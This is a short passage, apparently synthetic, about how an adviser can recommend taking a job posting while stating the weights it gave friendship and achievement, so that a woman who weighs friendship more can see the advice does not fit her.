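An adviser can recommend an option and still leave the weighting to the person if it states the weights it used. If the woman asks for a recommendation, it could reply that it would take the posting, that this treats a unit of friendship as worth about the same as a unit of achievement, and that many sensible people would give friendship more weight. She may still follow the advice because it sounds confident. But if she gives friendship a weight of 1.5, she can see that the recommendation doesn't apply to her.
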